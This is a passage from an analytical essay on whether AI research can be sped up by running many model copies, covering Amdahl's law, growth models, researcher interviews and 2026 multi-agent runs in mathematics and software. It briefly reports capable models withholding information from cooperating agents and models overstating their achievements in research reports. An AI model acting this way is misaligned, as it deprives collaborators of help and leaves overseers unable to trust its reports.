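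Stronger models do not necessarily share more information. In an experiment described in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, models had instructions to maximize the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping one another, yet several of the capable ones withheld information. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. This supports Hanson's doubt that a shared goal is enough for good coordination. Explicit rules for what to send roughly doubled the results of models that had struggled with the task, and a small reward for sharing helped those that had withheld information. *MASBench* (2026) offers a standard way to compare such rules, using tasks in which each agent sees only part of the situation.

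When a task is very long, copies have different evidence because each reads a different part. A thousand reports of 10,000 tokens each total ten million tokens, too many for a model with room for one million to read at once. If a thousand copies each read one report and write a 200-token summary, a coordinator has only 200,000 tokens to read. This works if the copies know what to look for, but fails if every summary leaves out the important fact. A single copy could also read the reports one after another and keep notes, so the team mainly saves time.

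If an outside test blocks every change from a right answer to a wrong one during debate, then *b* in the simple model is zero, and accuracy can rise but not fall. Such a test also helps copies that don't communicate, as the repeated attempts to fix software faults showed. Communication adds most when the test can check individual steps, because every copy can then safely build on each verified step.

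Suppose a problem has seven steps and a copy gets each one right half the time. One attempt succeeds with probability 1/128, and eleven separate attempts have about an 8% chance of producing a solution. If the eleven copies instead all work on the same step, and a checker picks out a correct version before they move to the next, they fail at a step only when all eleven get it wrong. Their chance of solving the problem is above 99%, although the copies are no better at any step and make at most eleven attempts at each one in both cases. A proof checker can do this checking in mathematics once someone has broken the proof into steps. In most other research, it may take months to find out whether a step was right.

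## Whether research can be divided among many copies

Many forecasts about AI depend on copies doing AI research. By improving AI, the copies would create better or cheaper researchers, who could then improve it further. This might lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less.

There seem to be enough chips to run millions of copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model working on a research task for up to eight hours writes about 500,000 tokens, so that would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, though they consider anything from 2 million to 200 million possible. They assume that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers,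 so the question is how much faster research would go with millions.

### The part of a project that cannot be divided

Computer engineers faced the same question about processors. If a share *f* of a job can be divided among *n* workers and the rest must be done in sequence, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, describes how the indivisible part of a task limits the speedup from dividing the rest. Sotala applies it to digital minds. Suppose a project would take one copy ten days, and 90% of the work is divisible. A thousand copies can finish the divisible part in about 13 minutes, but the rest still takes a day. The project goes about 9.9 times faster, and even a million copies could not make it go 10 times faster.

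| Share of the work that is divisible | Speed-up with 10 copies | Speed-up with 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems, so the divisible part of the work grows while the sequential part stays about the same. If the nine days in the example consist of testing variants of a training method, a thousand copies could test a thousand times as many variants in the same ten days. Their total work would be about 900 times that of one copy.

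The two laws are compatible because Amdahl's law gives the time saved on a fixed project, while Gustafson's gives the extra work that fits into a fixed time. That extra work helps AI research only if it is worth doing. If the best variant is usually among the first hundred, testing another hundred thousand adds little. And if each project needs the result of the one before, the day of sequential work is repeated for every project.

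Tasks that only people can do limit the gains from copying, just as sequential work does. Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that the gain from AI in any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar model to separate two kinds of progress. More efficient AI allows more copies to run on the same chips, which has the same effect as adding researchers. More capable AI can take over tasks that people still do, which raises the limit on what the copies can achieve without adding copies. In this model, neither kind of progress can sustain an intelligence explosion without the other.

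### Duplicated effort in growth models

Amdahl's law assumes that workers never repeat one another's work. Economists' models of research allow for repetition, though only roughly. Chan and colleagues use a standard form:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ describes how progress responds to more researchers. If λ is 1, progress is a thousand times as fast with a thousand times as many researchers. If λ is 0.5, it is only about 32 times as fast, and doubling the number of researchers speeds it up by about 40%. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) calls an exponent below 1 a "parallelization penalty".

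Duplicated work is one reason research output can grow more slowly than the number of researchers. Suppose there are 1,000 worthwhile projects and each researcher picks one at random. A thousand researchers will cover about 632 of them, because many will pick the same ones. Ten thousand will cover nearly all 1,000, so ten times as many people get only 58% more done. A shared list of who is doing what would prevent most of the waste, but there would still be only 1,000 projects to do.

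The other exponent, β, measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality, progress speeds up when λ is greater than β and slows down when λ is smaller. Chan and colleagues average estimates for three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months. If λ were 0.7 with the same β, each doubling would take 24% longer than the last.

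A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should keep the figure below 2. Chan and colleagues suggest that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from hardware. The estimates also measure the number of researchers by counting people who published papers in each area. In two of the three areas, the range of plausible values includes some for which progress slows down. The calculation shows that an explosion is possible under reasonable assumptions, but the data are too weak to show that one is likely.

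### How many researchers a project can use

Even with a λ of 0.5, the formula sets no limit on how fast research can progress if enough researchers are added. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible.

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A bakery that doubles its staff, ovens and flour can at least bake a second batch of the same loaves, worth as much as the first. A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing of value, because anyone can already use the original result. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and combine the results.

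The available tools limit how many copies can usefully share a research project. Trammell imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run more tests at once. Trammell calls anything that helps researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work "parallelization technology". Examples include the simulator and Anthropic's software for running agents in teams.

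On this account, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for using them together. If a company has a million copies but can find separate useful work for only 50,000, the other 950,000 add nothing until its tools improve. What happens after AI takes over research therefore depends on how fast those tools get better.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result once AI does the research |
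|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The usual models hold, and an explosion is as likely as they imply |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than technology in general | An explosion still happens, but takes longer |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before but does not keep accelerating |

History cannot show which case applies. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers, not a shortage of ways to use them, has usually held technology back, so past data are little help in predicting what happens when researchers are plentiful. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that economists have checked their model only against growth of a few percent a year. Taken literally, the model implies that infinite labor would bring infinite progress in a finite time.

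One of two bottlenecks Trammell identifies in AI research is that experiments have "serial depth", or long chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the last. More chips allow more experiments to run side by side, but finishing any one sooner takes better technology, such as faster chips. A company could not avoid this by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

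The other bottleneck is coordination. Copies have to make different plans, spread out across the promising directions and combine their results. Finding better ways to do this is itself research that runs into the same limits.

However, Trammell grants AI teams several advantages over human ones:

- New copies do not need years of training before they can share code and experiment logs, which could cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together.
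- Each copy may become more intelligent, and so choose better research projects, much faster than people can.
- Copies would presumably not leave to start rival companies.
- Because neural networks are easier to change than brains, a team of AIs could eventually have more varied ways of thinking than a human team of the same size.

Copies today think much more alike than people do. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

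Trammell makes a good case that a ceiling exists but does not say where it is. Leading companies already coordinate thousands of people, and the one-time jump might let them use millions of copies before the ceiling matters. It is also not always wasteful for several teams to pursue the same goal. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the US Air Force, Nelson (1959) found that running parallel projects can be the most efficient policy in the early, cheap stages of development, especially when the aim is a large advance. As with repeated sampling, using more copies helps much less if they all take the same approach.

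### Copies of one able researcher

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum addressed how much it matters that copies think alike. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had posted the abstract of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper written with Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought. The paper defends the possibility of an intelligence explosion against philosophical critics. It assumes by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A commenter objected that two human researchers bring different ideas and training, while a second AI is only a clone of the first.

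Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented engineer at a leading AI company that could either copy her or hire the same number of other engineers. Ava's copies would arrive without new ideas, but they could retrain and develop some later, as engineers can. The pool of other engineers is limited, so the more the company hired, the further their average ability would fall below Ava's. Kirk-Giannini concluded that the total research effort would rise almost in proportion to the number of copies.

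The commenter agreed about the first few copies but expected diminishing returns after that, because a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" where nobody noticed Ava's blind spots. They also argued that science usually advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people, and doubted that asking five instances of ChatGPT for research ideas would produce ideas five times as good.

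Each argument is plausible for a different kind of work. Ava's copies would do well on a long list of separate, well-defined jobs, such as making a program run faster or testing a new setting. A company with millions of lines of code may take a long time to run out of such jobs. The blind spots matter more when someone has to decide what to work on. If Ava would dismiss the most promising line of research, ten thousand Avas would probably dismiss it too. The company could hire a few people who disagree with her or train some of the copies differently, but it would then no longer be relying only on exact copies.

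### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five AI researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, about how much copies would help. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company. Each copy had that person's skills but thought 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much mental labor. The copies ran on separate chips, and the supply of chips for experiments grew only at its usual rate.

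Overall, the researchers thought AI progress might be between 2 and 20 times faster. Their individual estimates varied a lot.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | AI progress in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' progress in 2 years; 30 years' in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' progress in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 60 years' progress in 3 years |
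| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' progress in about 4 months; 10 years' in 3 or 4 years |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' progress in 1 year; 10 years' in 1 or 2 |

By Amdahl's law, the share of the work that copies cannot speed up is about 5% if 900 times as much labor makes research 20 times as fast, and about half if it makes research twice as fast.

Most of the researchers thought the main obstacle would be the time it takes to run experiments. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so faster thinking would not help much. Another worried that the work might be hard to divide, or that researchers would "just create more work for each other" by having to review one another's code, as happens in large companies.

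The copies could still get more out of each experiment by avoiding bugs, stopping unpromising runs early and reading all the existing research before choosing what to test. The researchers disagreed most about the value of setting better priorities. Researcher 3 thought that this alone might speed up a project 10 to 100 times, while Researcher 5 put the gain at 5%. Several expected copies to run many more small experiments, since these are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code. But small experiments can mislead. For example, one researcher said that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2.

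One researcher suggested that a company could have an organized group of copies work on hard problems, then train the next model to imitate the group's combined output. Each copy of the new model might then do alone what had previously taken the whole group, in which case the extra copies would have led to a more capable mind.

Forethought found these five people through its own contacts, and they probably expected faster progress than most of their colleagues. They made their guesses before AI agents were writing most of the code at leading companies. The interviews are still useful because all five expected far less than a 900-fold gain, and most gave the same reason.

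### Computing power for experiments

The researchers' main worry is whether labor can stand in for computing power. If a bakery with ten ovens hires more bakers and they find ways to get more bread out of each oven, economists call bakers and ovens substitutes. If every loaf needs a fixed amount of oven time, the two are complements, and the new bakers don't increase the amount of bread.

Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow down a great deal if there were a tenth as many researchers. This is a good reason to think that researchers matter, but it doesn't show that having ten times more would speed progress up by as much. Similarly, a bakery that lost nine of its ten bakers would make much less bread, but hiring another ninety might not increase its output at all if the ovens were already full.

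Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far computing power and researchers can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how strongly companies shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a fixed supply of computing power limits what any number of researchers can achieve.

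Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. In the first, which measured computing power directly, σ was about 2.6. Chips had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had bought so many more of them that wages made up a smaller share of the total. In the second, which counted how many experiments close to the size of the leading models a company could afford, σ was about zero. Leading models had grown so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. In this version, extra copies would bring no progress without more large experiments. Better algorithms would not help either, because they make the leading models and the experiments more efficient by the same proportion.

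It is unclear which version is right. The data consist of only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used one-third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research and training, but the gap between them is large enough to make the result about large experiments very uncertain.

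Cunningham and colleagues consider the existing evidence inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could give different teams random amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

If small experiments can predict what will work in large models, copies could test far more ideas on the same chips. AI researchers already predict some properties of large models from much smaller ones, and copies might find better ways to do this. Some delays would remain, since a training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Copies could avoid part of the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

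Copies and experiments also compete for chips, so a company would stop adding copies well before they used them all. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Whether progress would keep accelerating

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI progress would keep accelerating even if AI systems took over the research, partly because exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, protein folding and weather forecasting. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but computers' intelligence did not increase nearly as much. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call it a strong assumption that growth could keep accelerating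 for long. They add that friction usually slows such growth in natural systems well before it becomes extreme.

The evidence concerns how well computers perform particular tasks as hardware improves, and does not show whether research by copies would follow the same pattern. If it did, each doubling of the number of copies would add the same amount of progress, and a million copies (about 20 doublings) would achieve only twice as much as a thousand (about 10). But research can also produce better methods, and whether a gain counts as small depends on the scale used to measure it, as it did with chess ratings.

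Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one area of research helps others and economic growth pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, growth becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. But Trammell notes that existing models leave out parallelization technology, so six years may be too short even if the rest of the model is right.

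Toby Ord describes an intermediate possibility in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He points out that diminishing returns alone can never halt progress in the standard models, but only because of the simple formula they use. He suggests that progress might accelerate while AI takes over more of the research and the time between generations of AI falls. It would then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, because each generation still takes some minimum time, and eventually level off as AI approached its limits. This could still transform AI within a few years.

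Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress has begun to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI capability on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests. By their rough calculation, this acceleration requires each one-point rise in the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That figure seems to be rising, but it depends heavily on what engineers report about their own productivity.

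### An experiment with growing teams

None of these studies measures how many copies can usefully work on the same research problem at once. Trammell proposes to test this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined task, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The fixed period matters because improvements get harder to find as a project goes on, and in a longer trial, that slowdown could look like the effect of too many researchers.

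Suppose that in one week ten agents cut the training time by 10%, a hundred cut it by 18%, and a thousand cut it by 19%. Most of the last 900 agents would then have been repeating work or getting in each other's way. If better coordination software let the thousand agents cut it by 25%, the limit would have risen, and the researchers could compare the gain with the cost of developing the software.

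The result would depend on how the experimenters allocated chips. If the agents shared a fixed number, the groups might stop improving because they had run out of computing power. If each agent had its own chips, the trial would come closer to measuring coordination alone, but would be less like a company with a limited supply. NanoGPT is also small enough that experiments on it finish quickly, so a trial could overstate how many copies would be useful on a leading model, where a single test may take weeks.

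## What large teams of AI agents have achieved

Trammell's proposed trial would change only the number of agents. In the biggest runs of 2026, AI companies instead wanted proofs, software or better models, and once they had them, they had little reason to repeat the job with fewer agents. As with debates among copies, only comparisons at equal budgets could show what the teamwork contributed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics, makes the same point.

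The runs are still worth examining because they used much better models, and sometimes far more agents, than the controlled experiments on small teams. The fullest record is in mathematics. Within about a month, one unreleased OpenAI model was used with thousands of agents on one problem, in September, and with one agent on each of thousands of problems, in the batch published in October.

### One agent on each of 4,000 problems

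On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

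The batch is more like Hanson's copied lawyer than a research team. Each problem was a separate job, so the agents didn't need to cooperate, and copying made the batch faster without making any single problem easier. If an attempt takes three hours, one copy would need about 16 months to get through the list, while 4,000 copies could finish in an afternoon.

The model solved or made progress on 372 problems, about 9% of the list. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of these as fully solved (roughly 234, or 6% of the list) and another 27% as solved in special cases. A mathematician who gave the model just one problem from the list would probably have seen no progress. OpenAI got hundreds of results by trying them all, without having to know beforehand which ones the model could make progress on.

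That works only if someone can tell the successes from the failures. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The rest depended on less reliable checks. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a sign error invalidated the argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Fourteen more proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

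The withdrawn papers also show that some of the results depended on others. One paper in the batch concerns whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof uses two other new results from the same release. A growing library of theorems lets agents benefit from one another's work without communicating, but an error in one theorem spreads to everything that depends on it.

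Two results did not follow the standard procedure. One of them, the most famous in the batch, shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in part of the region where they might lie. Leech and colleagues infer that this result took far more than three hours of computing. So the batch shows what single agents can do with a short attempt at each problem, but its most famous result may have needed much more computing.

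OpenAI's figure of 4,000 makes this batch easier to judge than earlier ones. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that summer, OpenAI said the tokens needed to find its solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, took this as the cost per problem and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. That number matters because solving ten problems out of ten is a very different result from solving ten out of a thousand.

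### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A month before the October release, the same model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in a finite time, at a point called a singularity. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a group of 10,000 agents showed that it can.

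OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of agents tried different approaches and pooled their insights. They reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. That many tokens would cost about $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

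| | Navier–Stokes, September | October batch |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1 | About 4,000 |
| Agents on each problem | About 10,000 | 1, in nearly all cases |
| Tokens for each solution | 130 billion | Very roughly 1 to 20 million |
| Exchange between agents | 2.7 million messages | None in nearly all cases |
| Check | Lean | Lean for 42% of the results |

If all 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes throughout, each wrote about 13 million tokens, which is within the range for a single October result. Together, they used enough tokens for between 6,500 and 130,000 attempts like those in October. OpenAI could therefore have attempted everything on the October list at least once with the tokens used for this one proof, provided failed attempts used no more tokens than successful ones.

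Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do as much work as one agent working for 100 years. Even if nine-tenths of that work was wasted, a single agent would have needed ten years to do the rest. By the definition used here, the team probably had a new ability, though it is unclear whether the problem required so much work.

OpenAI switched the agents to a better, further-trained version of the model during the run. Single agents then solved major problems in October, which makes it harder to assume that a small team would have failed in September. OpenAI published figures for one large run and no smaller ones for comparison.

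How much of the search the agents did themselves is also disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed forcing, the approach behind the proof. Another mathematician, Buckmaster, had been using it with Alpöge, an employee of Anthropic. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted the same method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumors about the proof's origins. The number of agents may have been essential if they found the right approach by trying many, but a large team would have been much less of an advantage if somebody had pointed them toward it.

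Using many agents did not always produce a solution. OpenAI started agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others at the same time. The agents working on problems other than Navier–Stokes used about 170 billion tokens, more than those working on Navier–Stokes, but the September announcement included only one Millennium solution.

### A research team with a shared record

In a smaller but better-documented case of teamwork, Google DeepMind announced on December 2, 2026 that its agents had proved part of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from 1984 about number systems called quadratic fields. Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this can fail in these larger systems, and an object called the class group measures how badly. The conjecture predicts that, on average across the imaginary quadratic fields, exactly two elements of this group return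 to the starting point after five steps. Mathematicians had proved the three-step version in 1971 but none of the later ones.

The agents ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, in a system called Cogentic. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that they worked under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. DeepMind says that it checked the main theorems in Lean, but it had not published the code by December 3. A Chinese account, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), describes how Cogentic divides the work:

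1. A coordinator splits the problem into several directions, and provers explore them in parallel.
2. One set of reviewers looks for faults in each draft. Another compares all the drafts from the same round to find blind spots that they share. Both sets treat every step as wrong, and every citation as fake, until they have strict proof otherwise.
3. If a draft fails, the system still saves any intermediate result that survives a second check. These results go into a permanent record, along with the dead ends.
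4. The next round starts from this record.

The record lets a later prover use a step that an earlier one found, which was not possible in Naskręcki's eleven separate attempts. Cogentic's coordinator is also not allowed to guess the answer or favor an approach. This seems sensible when every agent runs on the same model, because a mistaken idea that one copy finds plausible would probably seem plausible to the others too.

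Progress came in stages. The best earlier bound allowed the average to grow roughly as the fourth root of the size of the fields. Cogentic first reduced the bound to a power of the logarithm of that size, which grows far more slowly, and then to a fixed number. The researchers pushed for the exact value, and the agents showed that the average was greater than 1 before proving that it was 2. More provers could have explored more directions at each stage, but it is far from clear that they could have skipped the stages.

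One idea behind the proof is simple. An element *x* returns to the start after five steps if 5*x* = 0. Cogentic used *y* for the double of *x* and replaced this condition with two simpler ones, 2*x* = *y* and 2*y* = −*x*. Together they mean that 4*x* = −*x*, and therefore 5*x* = 0. This made the problem about as hard as the three-step version, though the agents then had to use methods from a different field to count the solutions. Cogentic needed only one prover to have the idea and reviewers to approve it. It therefore avoided the problem that skeptics raised about general relativity, which is that nobody knows how to divide an insight among many minds.

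Pagano understood the approach only after the agents had completed the proof. He then turned it into a general method for any odd prime and gave it to the agents. With it, Cogentic found a new proof of the 1971 theorem and the results for a second paper, while another DeepMind system, Aletheia 2, improved the known bound for seven steps. Cogentic has also worked on other problems without a mathematician. A week earlier, Google had posted six papers, 274 pages in all, that Cogentic produced from the problem statements alone, as 杨 (2026) reported in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*.

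There is no public record of how many provers worked on Cohen–Lenstra or how a single agent did on the same problem, so nobody outside Google can say how much the team added to what Gemini 4 could do alone. An earlier Google DeepMind system allows a better comparison. Tandemly's *The model scored 19%. The system scored 48%* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath by itself and 48% in a team with parallel workstreams, a record of failed attempts and required reviews.

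Extra computing might explain that gain, though a better model can't. GPT-5 also solved many more problems on the easier tiers when it had 32 separate attempts at each. A fair test would compare the team with Gemini 3.1 Pro using the same number of tokens and some method of choosing among its own attempts.

Google (2026) reports that agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model from its lighter line, solved seven open problems while working together for hours or days. This suggests that good organization can partly make up for a smaller model, but again we don't know how many of the seven one agent could have solved with the same amount of computing.

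Parallel provers may also contribute less variety than their number suggests. *Bolzano* (2026) describes an open system with a similar cycle, in which several provers read the same documents and only a verifier may change them. It warns that provers with a common starting point won't necessarily take independent approaches or make independent errors. A stricter verifier keeps mistakes out of the shared documents, but it doesn't supply an approach that none of the provers thought of.

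### Software and the problem of merging

The 500,000-line program mentioned earlier is Bun, which runs JavaScript code. Genewein and colleagues cite its developer Sumner's account of moving it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Finishing in under two weeks required translating at least 36,000 lines a day.

Parallel agents are unusually well suited to translating programs. The original program already defines what each part must do, so agents can work on different files without first agreeing on a design. They can also run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. Agents writing a new program from a vague description have neither advantage.

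The files still have to work together. Suppose one agent changes how a function reports errors while another translates ten files that rely on the old method. Each agent's tests may pass, and the software that combines their work will not flag a conflict because the agents never edited the same line. The fault appears only when someone runs the whole program.

Testing the whole program after each change would catch this problem, but then the changes have to be tested one at a time. If each test run takes ten minutes, a project can accept at most 144 changes a day, however many agents it has. Testing changes in batches is faster, but when a batch fails, someone has to find out which change caused the failure.

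Token prices also suggest that writing out the code is a small part of the work. At about ten tokens a line, 500,000 lines take 5 million tokens, which would cost about $250 at the GPT-6 Astra price used in Willison's estimate. A real project costs far more because agents also read the old code, run tests, fix mistakes and redo work that did not fit. Adding agents reduces writing time almost in proportion to their number, but it also creates more work to merge. Finishing the Bun project in two weeks is impressive, but it does not show how much the extra agents helped, because we don't know how long a tenth as many would have taken.

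Searching for security flaws requires less merging of agents' work. Genewein and colleagues also list a project in which OpenAI's agents found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. Each flaw would let an ordinary user gain powers reserved for administrators. Agents can search different parts of the code, test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, and report it without waiting for the others. Patching is harder to do in parallel because each patch has to fit with the rest of the kernel.

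### AI research

AI research shares some of these advantages when the goal is narrow. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Ways to measure each failure already existed, and experiments on small models are relatively cheap, so the agents could try a method, see its score and try another. The study compared agents with people, so it provides little evidence about how many agents the work required.

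Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) set models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The results were just as measurable as those at Anthropic, so a lack of feedback does not explain the failure. The models presumably lacked a good enough idea or used their experiments to test the wrong ideas.

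More copies might have found the idea eventually, but the attempts are expensive. If one attempt in a thousand would succeed and each costs $3,000, a 95% chance of success costs about $9 million. Nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. The models also overstated their achievements in their reports. In a team of thousands, a coordinator that relied on such reports would keep assigning agents to approaches that had not worked.

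The broadest evidence comes from whole companies. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This fits Amdahl's law if copies speed up the writing of code while people or experiments limit the rest of the work.

In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements may be right. AI's contribution could have grown in the weeks between them, or it could have kept progress steady as improvements got harder to find, which would matter a great deal without showing up as acceleration. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and neither statement separates the effect of more agents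 from those of better models and more chips.

### Where numbers have paid off

The table sorts these projects by three features that affect how useful extra copies are.

| Work | Separate targets | Check on the result | Parts that can proceed at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October mathematics batch | About 4,000 | Lean for 42% of results | Nearly all |
| Finding flaws in Linux | Nearly a thousand found | Attempts to exploit the flaw | Nearly all |
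| Translating Bun | Many files in one program | Comparison with the original | Most of the writing, less of the merging |
| Reducing known failures in small models | Ten | Measured behavior | Many |
| Navier–Stokes and Cohen–Lenstra | One problem each | Lean | Different approaches, but later steps build on earlier ones |
| Inventing a training method | One | Measured gain | Experiments, once someone has an idea |
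| Improving an AI company's leading models | One | Slow and expensive tests | Much of the coding, less of the rest |

The case for using more agents is strongest in the top two rows, where the total grows as more agents work through more targets. Trying many problems also protects a company against bad luck and bad judgment, because it can still succeed if it is wrong about most of them. In the lower rows, success depends more on finding the right approach, and a better model may help more than another thousand copies of the old one.

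Almost all the clear successes had a reliable check, but Epoch AI's test shows that having one is not sufficient. Navier–Stokes and Cohen–Lenstra are the best evidence that organized agents can achieve more than many separate attempts, since in both cases the agents built on shared work. However, companies chose to announce these successes, and a large team's failure would be much less likely to appear in the news.

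OpenAI could run a better test using the more than 3,600 October problems on which its model failed to make progress. It could divide these at random between teams of copies that communicate and the same number of copies that cannot communicate, using the same model and number of tokens for both. The company could then measure how much of the benefit came from teamwork. According to Constantin, an independent panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI has asked AI companies to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models, so the test may have to wait until the model is public.
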